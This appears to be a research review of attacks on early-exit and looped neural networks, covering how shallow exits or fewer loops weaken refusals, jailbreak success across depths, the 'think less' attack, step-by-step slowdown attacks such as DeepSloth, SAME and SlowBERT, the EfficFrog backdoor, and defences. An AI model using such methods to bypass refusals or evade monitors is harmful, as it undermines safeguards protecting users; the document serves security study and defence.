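An early exit could skip the layers that make a model refuse. *SABER* (Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2025) found that language models' safety mechanisms are mostly in the middle-to-late layers. Models seem to recognize harmful requests in much earlier layers. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained small classifiers (probes) to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a single layer's hidden state. In Qwen3-4B, the probes worked well from the first transformer layer onwards and became steadier with depth.

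Late layers may also be where a jailbreak takes effect. Liu and colleagues compared the hidden states for a harmful request that a model refuses with those for a disguised version of it. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, some disguised requests stayed fairly close to the original through the middle layers, then moved sharply away after layer 25. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack overrides the refusal late in the pass. *HARC* (2026) reports a compatible result in Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden-state direction associated with harmful requests is most similar to the direction associated with refusing around layer 12, and the two diverge most between layers 20 and 28.

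If this is right, the best place to stop would be after the refusal has formed and before a jailbreak can override it. Najmuldeen and Mousavi's results for Llama 3 are consistent with this, since all three exits come after layer 12 and the success rate more than doubles from layer 21 to layer 32. But the success rate could also be lower at the earlier exits because the model is less capable there, and there is no comparable jump for Llama 2. A probe also shows only that a layer contains some information, not that the model uses it.

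Stopping early in another part of a system can be harmful even when the language model itself runs in full. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) tested LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. In one example, the model gave a safe answer when the image encoder ran normally, but gave harmful answers when it received the image's representation from layer 10 or 11 of the encoder instead. The harmful answers were coherent, so lost ability can't explain them. A plausible explanation is that safety training never covered image representations of this kind.

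### Looped models lose refusals first

Stopping a looped model early can remove refusals while leaving most of its ability intact. Azizi and colleagues ran the Ouro models with unchanged weights but fewer than the usual four loops. At two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra reasoning training, still solved 69.2% of maths problems, compared with 77.5% at four. But it gave harmful help on 20.5% of harmful requests, up from 3.8% at four. Azizi and colleagues discarded garbled answers before counting, and 99% of the two-loop answers passed this filter, so broken text does not explain the increase.

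The model could still recognize harmful requests. After a single loop, a probe separated them from harmless ones almost as well as at full depth. But the direction associated with refusing was still far from its final form. When Azizi and colleagues added the full-depth direction to the one-loop model's hidden state, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91%, and refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 49% to 69%. Their explanation is that standard safety training adjusts the output at only one depth, so nothing requires the model to be able to refuse earlier.

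Ouro's learned exit gate doesn't compensate by giving harmful requests many more loops than harmless ones. At the setting that exits earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.439 loops on harmful prompts and 2.397 on harmless ones.

Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, had already found that its answers to 330 plain harmful requests became safer with more loops, even beyond the four used in training. But when Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Ouro against GCG and two other automated jailbreak methods in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, the attacks generally succeeded more often with more loops.

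| Measure | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, harmful help on plain requests (Azizi and colleagues) | 62.2% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B, harmful answers to plain requests (Wang, Qi and colleagues) | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreak success (Wang, Qi and colleagues) | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, harmful answers to plain requests (Wang, Qi and colleagues) | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
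| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreak success (Wang, Qi and colleagues) | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

The two groups' jailbreak results conflict. Azizi and colleagues tried three fixed jailbreak templates, and the strongest succeeded against Ouro-2.6B-Thinking 71.7% of the time at four loops and 83.0% at one. The groups used different versions of the models, and a fixed template is a weaker test than searching for a prompt that works. Filtering out incoherent answers may also matter. At one loop, only 98 of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's 260 answers to harmful requests were coherent enough to count, so some of the apparent safety of one-loop models in the other experiment may come from garbled text.

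Further training can make the effect of depth much larger. After Wang, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on examples of safe answers, jailbreaks succeeded 3.3% of the time at two loops and 42.5% at four. Forcing full depth would do more damage here than in any of the other results. But the model was safer at two loops partly because it refused too much. In one test, it refused 62.8% of harmless prompts at two loops and 1.2% at four, although in another test the shares were 7.8% and 4.3%.

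An attacker wouldn't need to know how many loops a model will run, because jailbreaks built for one depth often work at others. With four versions of each GCG attack, one built for each depth, at least one version succeeded against the original Ouro-1.4B 90% of the time.

Both groups reduced the problem by training at several depths. SafeBridge, a method from Wang, Qi and colleagues, cut average jailbreak success on Ouro-1.4B from 50.4% to 4.6%. Azizi and colleagues applied safety training at randomly chosen depths. On Huginn, this kept the rate of harmful help at or below 4% at every depth from one to 32 loops, while standard training left it at 19.4% at four loops. It worked less well on Ouro-1.4B, which still refused 58.5% of harmless requests at one loop.

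### Longer reasoning and attacks that cut it short

The best-known evidence that extra computation improves safety comes from longer chains of thought, not more layers per token. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. When the rules were unambiguous, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases they almost never succeeded. For example, the models became better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at its lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at its highest.

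Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, however, with requests for dangerous information, where an attacker could often rephrase the request so that answering no longer clearly broke the rules. Some attacks also failed when the model used very little computation, worked when it used more, and failed again when it used more still. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that with so little computation, the model couldn't do what the attacker wanted. The same lack of ability may protect Llama 3's shallow exits.

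They also introduced an attack called "think less", which tries to shorten a model's reasoning so that other attacks work better. They combined a prompt found by human testers with 64 examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A monitor could flag the attack, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often when reasoning was unusually long (the longest 5% of cases) than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

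*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) narrowed this finding. It reports that longer reasoning in open models improved or preserved robustness when only the final answer counted. When the attacker could also see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, since each extra step is another chance to reveal something harmful. The 2026 looped-model experiments bear more directly on depth per token, and they don't support a general rule that more computation is safer.

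### Forcing full depth or forcing an early stop

As with oversight, an attacker who forces full depth on an ordinary language model with added exits only gets back the ordinary model, and its safety tests still apply if the developer ran them at full depth. Relying on tests of the early-exit version is more dangerous. If a company measured Llama 3's resistance to jailbreaks at exit 15 and reported a 4% attack success rate, that figure would be wrong for any request that reached the last layer. Forcing an early stop would probably help a jailbreaker little, since the model's shallow exits are less capable and no easier to attack.

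Whether stopping early makes a looped model harder to misuse depends on the attack. Extra loops can make the model more vulnerable to optimized jailbreaks, so a jailbreak prompt that also pushed the model to its maximum number of loops could remove the benefit of stopping early. For plain harmful requests, stopping early is the greater danger, at least in models whose safety training covered only full depth. This failure is also easier to cause because it doesn't require an attacker. An operator could cause it by halving the number of loops to save money, and ordinary test scores may drop only slightly.

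An attacker might be able to cause such a cut by flooding a server like the one Du and colleagues built before sending a harmful request. It is unclear whether this would weaken refusals, because that server would process only the prompt with fewer loops and still run four for every generated token, whereas Azizi and colleagues reduced the loops for all tokens. Protecting against this kind of attack would require a minimum number of loops, which a hard cap doesn't provide.

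## How do attackers keep early-exit image networks running to the last layer?

Attackers keep an early-exit image network running to its last layer by adding a faint pattern to the picture that keeps confidence low at every exit. If they have the network's weights, they can do this to almost any picture. Without the weights, they have made networks slower but have not stopped early exits altogether.

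### From wrong answers to wasted computation

Most early attacks on neural networks tried to make them give wrong answers, but in 2020 two groups tried to make them do more computation. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observed that two inputs of the same size can take a network very different amounts of time and energy to process. A sponge example is an input designed to make the network use as much time and energy as possible.

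A genetic algorithm found the sponge examples. It starts with a pool of random inputs, measures how much work each one takes to process, keeps the tenth that take the most, and combines and alters these to make the next pool. The white-box version estimates the work from the network's internal operations, while the black-box version uses only response times or energy measurements. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, the black-box version found 50-character inputs that raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

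Image networks were much harder to slow down. They usually scale every picture to the same size and run it through the same layers, so the attack could only target the energy that some specialised chips save by skipping multiplications by zero. Pictures that produced fewer zeros inside the network raised its estimated energy use by 1% to 3%.

Attacks can cancel much larger savings in adaptive networks. *ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) attacked networks that switch off some of their parts on easy images. Its method uses the network's intermediate outputs to work out how the image affects energy use, then alters the image to increase it. The paper measured how much of the network's saving the attack cancelled. For example, if a network needs 100 units of computation at full depth but only 60 for a particular image, an attack that raises the 60 to 92 cancels 80% of the saving. In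 the best case, ILFO cancelled the entire saving.

ILFO worked better on some networks than on others. *GradMDM* (2023) reports that, in tests on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ILFO cancelled 81.4% of the computational saving in SkipNet, whose gates skip blocks of layers, and 91.1% in SACT, which stops early. It cancelled only 49.6% in a version of SkipNet that used reinforcement learning to save more computation. GradMDM's own attack cancelled almost all of the saving in SACT and the ordinary SkipNet. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026), ILFO was unstable on networks that vary how much of each layer they use, and *GradAuto* addressed this by balancing the attack's influence across the gates.

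### How DeepSloth works

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, designed an attack called DeepSloth for early-exit networks. They first tested whether attacks that cause wrong answers also slow a network down. One such attack cut an early-exit network's accuracy from 89% to 10%, but the network stopped sooner than before because it was confident in its wrong answers. To slow the network down, an attacker has to make it unsure at every exit.

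DeepSloth does this by adding a perturbation, a set of small changes to the image's pixel values. For a single image, it works as follows:

1. Run the altered image through the network and record the class probabilities at every exit before the last.
2. Measure how far each exit is from a uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability, and add up the results.
3. Use the network's gradients to find out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce this total, and move each value by 0.002 in that direction.
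4. Trim any change larger than 0.03, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that people don't notice the alteration.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds.

In symbols, the attack looks for the perturbation v that minimises

L(F₁(x + v), u) + L(F₂(x + v), u) + … + L(F_K−1(x + v), u)

while keeping every entry of v between −0.03 and 0.03. Here x is the image, F₁ to F_K−1 are the predictions of all the exits except the last, and u is the uniform prediction. L is the cross-entropy, which for a uniform target is the average of −log p over the classes, where p is the probability that the exit gives to each class.

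With ten classes, an exit that gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each has a loss of 4.15. An exit that gives every class 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, the lowest possible. Its highest probability is then only 0.1, which is below any sensible confidence threshold, and its entropy is as high as it can be. The same loss therefore works against networks that stop on high confidence and those that stop on low entropy. The attack doesn't have to reach a uniform prediction, as long as no exit meets its stopping condition.

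Hong and colleagues also made perturbations that work on many images. The class-universal version minimises the loss over training images from one class, and the universal version over images from all classes. Both are weaker than a perturbation made for a single image, but an attacker can reuse them without further computation. Making a universal perturbation from 250 images took two seconds on one graphics processor, while making separate perturbations for 10,000 test images took 44 seconds.

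### Measuring the lost savings

Hong and colleagues defined a measure called efficacy to compare networks with different numbers of layers. For each fraction of the network's full computation, they plotted the share of test images that had already left through an early exit. Efficacy is the area under this curve. It is close to 1 when most images leave very early, and 0 when no image leaves early.

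Suppose a network can stop after 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its full computation, and that out of 100 images, 60 exit at 25%, 20 at 50%, 10 at 75% and 10 at the end. The share of images that have exited is 0 up to the 25% mark, then 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. Efficacy is the area under these steps, 0.25 × (0 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.575. This is also the average saving, because the images use 42.5% of the full computation on average. If an attack sends all 100 images to the last layer, efficacy falls to 0. Hong and colleagues joined the points with straight lines instead of steps, which would give about 0.7 for the original 100 images, but the difference shrinks as the number of exits grows.

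The experiments used four networks. VGG-16 and MobileNet had 14 exits each and ResNet-56 had 27, and all three stopped when confidence reached a threshold. MSDNet, which Huang and colleagues designed for early exit, had six exits and stopped when entropy was low. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives efficacy with thresholds that let early exit reduce accuracy by at most 5% of its maximum.

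| Network | Images | No attack | Perturbation for each image | Perturbation for each class | One perturbation for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
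| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-56 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Perturbations made for each image cut efficacy by 90% to 100% in every network. On CIFAR-10, they raised VGG-16's computation from roughly a quarter of the full amount to nearly all of it. Lowering the thresholds barely helped. VGG-16's efficacy still fell to 0.04 when early exit was allowed to reduce its accuracy by up to 15%.

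A single perturbation for all images lowered efficacy far less. It had little effect on MSDNet, although it did more than random noise, which lowered efficacy by about 3% at most. The kind of limit on the perturbation also matters. When Hong and colleagues limited the sum of the pixel changes instead of the largest change, VGG-16 kept an efficacy of 0.12 on CIFAR-10.

### How much delay does this cause?

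Hong and colleagues measured the delay in a system that splits MSDNet between a small device and a cloud server. The device runs the network up to its first exit and sends the image to the server only if confidence at that exit is too low. Each round trip takes about 11 milliseconds. Without an attack, the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images, so the average delays were 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. The DeepSloth attack raised those shares to 96% and 99.97%, and both average delays to about 11 milliseconds.

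The paper summarises this as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in latency. Its averages give a factor of 1.5 for Tiny ImageNet but about 22 for CIFAR-10. The figure of five seems to come from dividing the added delay by the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image, not by the normal delay.

Making a DeepSloth perturbation for one image takes more computation than it makes the victim waste. DeepSloth is therefore an inefficient way to run up someone's computing bill, unless the attacker can reuse a perturbation or the delay itself harms the victim. The extra computation would matter much less to an attacker who needed full depth only once, to get past a safety measure that depended on limited computation.

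### Slowing a network without changing its answer

The standard attack also sharply lowers the network's accuracy. VGG-16's fell from 88% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and from 57% to 2% on Tiny ImageNet. This is a side effect, since the attack's loss leaves out the last exit. It presumably happens because the last layer receives the disrupted output of earlier layers.

An attacker can avoid most of this damage by lowering the top probability, which the confidence rule checks, without changing which class has it. The network's answer depends only on that class. With ten classes, for example, an exit could give "dog" a probability of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. The top class would still be "dog", but its probability would be far too low for the network to stop there.

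Hong and colleagues used this difference to make a version of DeepSloth that aims for a prediction that slightly favours the correct class. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it left accuracy at 81% and cut efficacy to 0.02. Favouring a wrong class instead cut accuracy to 4% and efficacy to 0.01. An attacker who has the weights and knows the correct class can therefore choose whether the slowdown comes with mistakes, although preserving the answers doesn't work on every image.

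An attacker would have to change the top answer at one or more exits to defeat a patience rule, but the last layer could still give the right answer. Hong and colleagues tested only confidence and entropy rules.

Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor that tracks only output quality may miss slowdowns that preserve the answer, and would need to track something else, such as timing. A company that checked only whether its model's answers were correct could therefore miss an input that pushed the model to full depth.

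### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network, make perturbations for it and hope that they also work on the real target. Hong and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of substitute. When the target was VGG-16, which had an efficacy of 0.77 without an attack, the results were:

| Substitute | Target's efficacy | Target's accuracy |
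|---|---|---|
| MSDNet with the same training images | 0.63 | 78% |
| VGG-16 with 10% of the training images | 0.66 | 81% |
| VGG-16 with 50% of the training images | 0.45 | 72% |
| VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection | 0.63 | 83% |

None of these attacks came close to disabling the exits, and their effects varied. Perturbations made for VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.87. Perturbations made for MSDNet slowed SkipNet, which has no exits and decides block by block what to skip. They reduced its average saving from about 50% to 32% and its accuracy from about 94% to 37%.

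Shumailov and colleagues found a similar gap with translation models. Sponge examples raised energy use or running time by a factor of 26 to 43 on the model they were made for, but by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.3 when sent to another model.

An attacker without the weights might still reach full depth, because an average efficacy of 0.45 is compatible with some images running to the last layer, and one such image might be enough. An attacker who can time the network's responses could also search for better inputs, as Shumailov and colleagues did with Azure. Hong and colleagues didn't test such a search on early exits. It would probably be slow, because genetic algorithms need a great many queries and each query takes longer as the attack improves (*Energy-Latency Attacks*, 2025).

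### Attacks planted during training

An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't have to alter each input so carefully. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that someone who controls only a few of a model's training updates can raise its energy use on every input it later receives. This could happen when a company outsources training or when many devices train one model together. The attack makes each layer use more energy and can cancel almost all the savings from specialised chips, but it doesn't force an early-exit network to run more layers.

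An attack that does target the exits came in 2023. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Their attack, EfficFrog, assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process and then distributes the finished model. It has two stages:

1. Find a small patch that makes a normal early-exit network as unsure as possible at every exit, whatever picture it appears on. This is the trigger.
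2. Train the network to classify clean pictures correctly at every exit, and to give uniform predictions at the exits before the last when a picture contains the trigger.

Training puts more weight on uncertainty at the earlier exits, because a network that stops at one of them never reaches the later ones. Chen and colleagues added the trigger to 5%, 10% or 15% of the training pictures. With 5%, a VGG-19 network ran an average of 3.42 blocks of layers on CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger, and with 15% it ran 4.10. With two older backdoors that cause wrong answers, it averaged only 1.02 to 1.08 blocks. Those backdoors make the network confident, as do the ordinary attacks that Hong and colleagues tried.

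EfficFrog didn't force every image to the last layer. Efficacy on images with the trigger was between 0.49 and 0.68, so the networks still saved roughly half of their computation. DeepSloth removed more of the savings when the attacker had the network's weights, but it needed a new perturbation for each image, while EfficFrog's backdoor works on any image with the trigger patch.

On clean pictures, the altered networks had almost the same speed and accuracy as normal ones, so ordinary tests of a downloaded model would probably not reveal the attack. The depth a model used in those tests would not predict its depth on an input with the trigger.

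### How well do defences work?

Adversarial training, the standard defence against altered images, adds such images to the training set. Hong and colleagues tested several versions of it on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. Without the defence, DeepSloth cut efficacy to 0.01. Training on images designed to cause wrong answers raised efficacy under attack to about 0.33, and training on DeepSloth images raised it to 0.44. Both are well below the normal 0.77, so the attack still made the network do much more work.

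The protection also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to about 72%. Training on ordinary attack images reduced efficacy on unaltered images to between 0.53 and 0.61. Training on DeepSloth's images alone kept it at 0.74 but left the network easier to fool into wrong answers. Training on both kinds of image brought efficacy under DeepSloth back down to 0.33. Hong and colleagues suggested flagging users whose images get past the early exits unusually often, which might catch repeated attacks but not a single one.

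In *SoK*, a 2025 review of attacks on adaptive systems, Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues tried to remove DeepSloth's perturbations with two defences that need less computation, JPEG compression and slight blurring. On ResNet-56, the attack had cut efficacy from 0.54 to 0.01 and accuracy from 78% to 20%. Compression raised efficacy only to 0.08, though accuracy recovered to 52%. Blurring raised efficacy to 0.33 and accuracy to 57%. An attacker who expected the blurring could probably design perturbations to survive it.

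Detectors had mixed results too. In the same review, their accuracy at separating altered inputs from normal ones ranged from 51%, barely above chance, to 85.6%. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2025) give 87% as the best result in *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems*. At that accuracy, an attacker could try several inputs until one got through.

Even these results may be too favourable to the defences. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests of multi-exit defences could overestimate them by always attacking the same set of exits. The paper studies attacks that cause wrong answers, but tests of slowdown defences could have a similar flaw. For example, DeepSloth weights every exit equally, but a smarter attacker might concentrate on whichever exit was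 still confident enough to stop the network.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found that, as of mid-2025, most attacks still needed access to the model's weights, and nobody had systematically tested newer designs such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. In a 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues examine when a slowdown makes a system fail. That depends on how much spare time the system has and whether it limits the work that enters each stage, so a network that runs four times as many layers may still meet its deadline.

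## Do the same attacks work on early-exit language models?

Slowdown attacks work well against early-exit language classifiers, which assign a single label to a text. Three teams showed this in 2023, and one team's attack worked almost as well without access to the model's weights. But nobody appears to have published such an attack on an early-exit model that generates text, which is the kind of model the argument about chain of thought concerns.

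### Why text is harder to attack

DeepSloth, the attack on image networks, uses the gradient to change every pixel value slightly. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker with the weights can calculate a gradient for the embedding too. But following that gradient usually leads to a point between the embeddings of real words, which doesn't correspond to any text. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) also point out in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* that changing a single word or character can shift the output a lot. An attacker therefore has to test actual word or character replacements instead of taking many tiny steps.

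A replacement can also change what the text means. If an attacker turns "a good film" into "a bad film", a classifier of film reviews should give a different answer. The 2023 attacks therefore limit how many words they change or how far the new sentence may drift from the old one, but these limits don't always work. In one altered text that Coalson and colleagues print, "Mount Olympus" becomes "Install Olympus". In another, "He" becomes "Her" in a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, so the correct answer has probably changed too. Some of the accuracy losses in these studies may therefore reflect damaged text more than mistakes by the model.

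### How the attacks search for slow text

All three teams attacked versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa. Most of the models had 12 layers with an exit after each one. The texts came from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and the models had to choose one of two or three labels for each text.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, built an attack called SAME, which needs the weights. They used it on DeeBERT, which stops when entropy is low, and on PABEE, the patience rule that Zhou and colleagues proposed. SAME works as follows:

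1. Use the gradient to find the words that most influence the exits.
2. Make 100 altered versions of such a word, either by adding typos and lookalike characters or by swapping in other words.
3. Discard any text with more than 10% of its words changed, keep the five that make the model run the most layers, and repeat.

The gradient comes from a loss that covers both stopping rules:

loss = Σ wᵢ × [λUᵢ + (1 − λ)Dᵢ]

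Uᵢ measures how far exit i's prediction is from giving every label the same probability, which is also DeepSloth's target. Dᵢ measures how far the prediction is from a target label that always differs from the previous exit's target. With two labels, the targets alternate between positive and negative, and a model that followed them would never build up any patience. λ sets the balance between the two parts. The weights wᵢ grow for exits beyond the one where the model currently stops, because the attack has little to gain from exits that the text already gets past.

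Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SlowBERT*, designed a search that needs no gradients. It deletes each word in turn to see which deletions delay the exit most. It then works through the words in that order, trying typos, lookalike characters and similar words, and keeps the version with the highest score:

score = 100 × P − C

P is the layer where the model stopped, and C is the cross-entropy between that exit's probabilities and a uniform prediction. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.9 and two versions of a review both stop at layer 4, one with a top probability of 0.97 and the other with 0.91. If the classifier has two labels, they score 398.2 and 398.7. The search keeps the second because its top probability is closer to the threshold, below which the model would continue to layer 5. Any version that reaches layer 5 scores close to 500, higher than either.

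Coalson and colleagues created WAFFLE by adapting two existing attacks designed to cause wrong answers. TextFooler tries replacing words with synonyms that are the same part of speech and keep the sentence similar in meaning, and A2T uses gradients to speed up the search for replacements. The researchers replaced the attacks' original goal with a score that rises as the exits approach uniform predictions. They tested WAFFLE on DeeBERT, PABEE and PastFuture, which combines the predictions of the exits so far with estimates of what later exits will predict.

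### How many extra layers do the models run?

SAME removed 80% of the computational saving on average. The table gives results for film reviews, using whichever version of the attack (typos or new words) slowed each model more. The layer counts follow from the speedups that Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Average layers, no attack | Average layers, SAME | Texts using at least 11 of 12 layers, no attack | Texts using at least 11 of 12 layers, SAME |
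|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | 5.0 | 10.9 | 3% | 77% |
| DeeBERT rule on RoBERTa | 5.2 | 7.8 | 0.3% | 18% |
| PABEE on ALBERT | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0% | 53% |
| PABEE on BERT | 7.2 | 11.4 | 10% | 88% |

The attack doesn't need to change much text. The word-swapping version removed 90% of DeeBERT's saving when it could change up to 10% of the words, the usual limit, and still removed 70% when Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to 3%.

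Gu and colleagues say SAME slows models by up to five times. The largest average slowdown in SAME's main results is about 2.6 times, and a fivefold average was impossible there because early exit had made the models at most 3.6 times faster. In the worst case, SlowBERT raises computation to 4.57 times the normal amount. SlowBERT slowed some models more because they normally stopped very early. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, for example, ALBERT used an average of 1.9 layers on film reviews before the attack and 9.0 after it.

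RoBERTa resisted SAME much better than BERT. Chen and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's longer training on more text, so current models might also be harder to slow down. Making the model deeper helped little. SAME removed 89% of the saving from 24-layer BERT models and 93% from 12-layer ones.

SAME also cut DeeBERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90% to 64%. A variant designed to cause wrong answers cut it to 24% and slowed the model just as much. Unlike the image attack by Hong and colleagues, none of the three attacks is designed to keep the model's answers correct. An attacker who wanted a model to use its full depth for hidden reasoning would need an attack that does, because an error-prone model is of little use for a difficult task.

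### Attacks without the weights

Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out where a model stopped by timing it, since each extra layer adds time. Their program sends the model many ordinary texts and records how long each one takes. It sorts these times into clusters, tries every number of clusters from 2 to 24, and keeps the number that separates the times best. In their tests, this number matched the model's 12 exits. The program then assigns each new text to the cluster with the closest average time. It identified early exits almost perfectly and later ones more than 85% of the time.

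SlowBERT did nearly as well using these estimates in place of the true exit as it did with full access. The table gives the average number of layers ALBERT ran on film reviews.

| Stopping rule | No attack | Full access | Outputs and timing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.85 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Confidence of 0.95 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Patience of 3 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Patience of 7 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 |

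The search took an average of 28 to 138 queries per text, depending on the task, rule and level of access. An attacker could feasibly send that many to a public service, although the first round of timing needs many more. But Zhang and colleagues ran the model on their own server, and on a public service, network delays and other users' requests would probably make the timing less reliable. The attacker also needs a service that returns probabilities along with its answers.

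Coalson and colleagues describe the TextFooler version of WAFFLE as black-box because it uses no gradients, but its score requires the probabilities at every exit, which a public service would have no reason to reveal. Their experiments with substitute models are a better test of what an outsider could do. When the substitute differed from the target only in its random starting point, texts made for it cut PastFuture's efficacy (roughly, the share of computation saved) from 0.50 to 0.25 on one task. When the substitute used BERT and the target used ALBERT, efficacy under the patience rule fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. Chen and colleagues found that attacks transferred better between different models. Texts made for other models removed 10% to 55% of DeeBERT's saving and 12% to 39% of PABEE's.

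An outsider might prefer a phrase that slows the model on any text. To look for one, Coalson and colleagues put each of 1,000 random words at the start of a sample of film reviews. The most effective, "unable", cut efficacy by 9% across the full test set, and by 18% when repeated three times. This trigger is far too weak to force full depth reliably, though a better search might find a stronger one.

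### Why do some changes slow a model down?

Making every exit unsure is enough to defeat a confidence rule but not a patience rule, because an exit can be almost completely unsure and still have a top answer. If eight exits in a row give "positive" a probability of 0.51, they all agree, and a model with a patience of seven stops. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSloth's goal in their own search to attack BERT with that patience setting. On a paraphrase recognition task, this raised the model's average depth only from 9.0 layers to 9.2, while SlowBERT's score raised it to 12.0.

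According to Gu and colleagues, *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models* (Varma, Numanoglu and colleagues, 2024) traced the slowdown to confidence that oscillates from layer to layer. For example, a model might give a review a 0.60 probability of being "positive" at the first exit, 0.42 at the second, 0.71 at the third and 0.45 at the fourth. The top answer changes at every exit, so a patience counter keeps resetting to zero. A confidence rule with a threshold of 0.9 would also keep the model running, but only because no peak reaches 0.9. A single peak above the threshold would end the pass, regardless of earlier swings.

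According to Gu and colleagues, Varma and colleagues also found that ordinary attacks meant to cause wrong answers slow language models down. The other teams called this slowdown small. Coalson and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on the stopping rule and the task. The table gives efficacy on two of their tasks: matching a question to a sentence that answers it (QNLI) and spotting duplicate questions (QQP).

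| Model | Task | No attack | Ordinary TextFooler | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | QNLI | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| PABEE | QNLI | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| PastFuture | QNLI | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| DeeBERT | QQP | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| PABEE | QQP | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| PastFuture | QQP | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The standard TextFooler attack removed more than half of PastFuture's compute saving on QNLI but made DeeBERT slightly faster on QQP. DeeBERT probably sped up because a model can be confident in a wrong answer and stop early, which is the explanation Hong and colleagues gave for images. Someone using TextFooler only to cause wrong answers could still unintentionally make a model run more layers.

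It is not clear that more complex stopping rules are more vulnerable. Coalson and colleagues conclude that they are, because WAFFLE reduced PastFuture's efficacy the most. But PastFuture started with higher efficacy, and on two of the four tasks that all three models share, WAFFLE removed a slightly larger fraction of DeeBERT's saving than of PastFuture's. DeeBERT also used a different base model, BERT, while the other two used ALBERT. Chen and colleagues found confidence-based and patience-based stopping about equally vulnerable.

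The kind of change seems to matter more than the number of changes. Coalson and colleagues found no relationship between the share of words that WAFFLE changed in a text and the number of layers it added. Of the 100 texts that slowed DeeBERT most on QQP, 84 had a verb that didn't match its subject and 31 had a changed name. They argue that BERT's confidence falls because it rarely saw such errors in training. That can't fully explain the slowdown, because the ordinary attacks produced many of the same errors but slowed the model much less.

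### Retraining the model or repairing the text

Adversarial training made the problem worse when Coalson and colleagues tried it on PABEE. They replaced a fifth of each training batch with attack texts, and the retrained models ran nearly every layer on both clean and attack texts, with an efficacy of 0.04. This left almost no savings for the attack to remove. Lowering the patience from six to two restored very little of the speed, except in one model, whose accuracy fell to 53% on a task with two possible answers.

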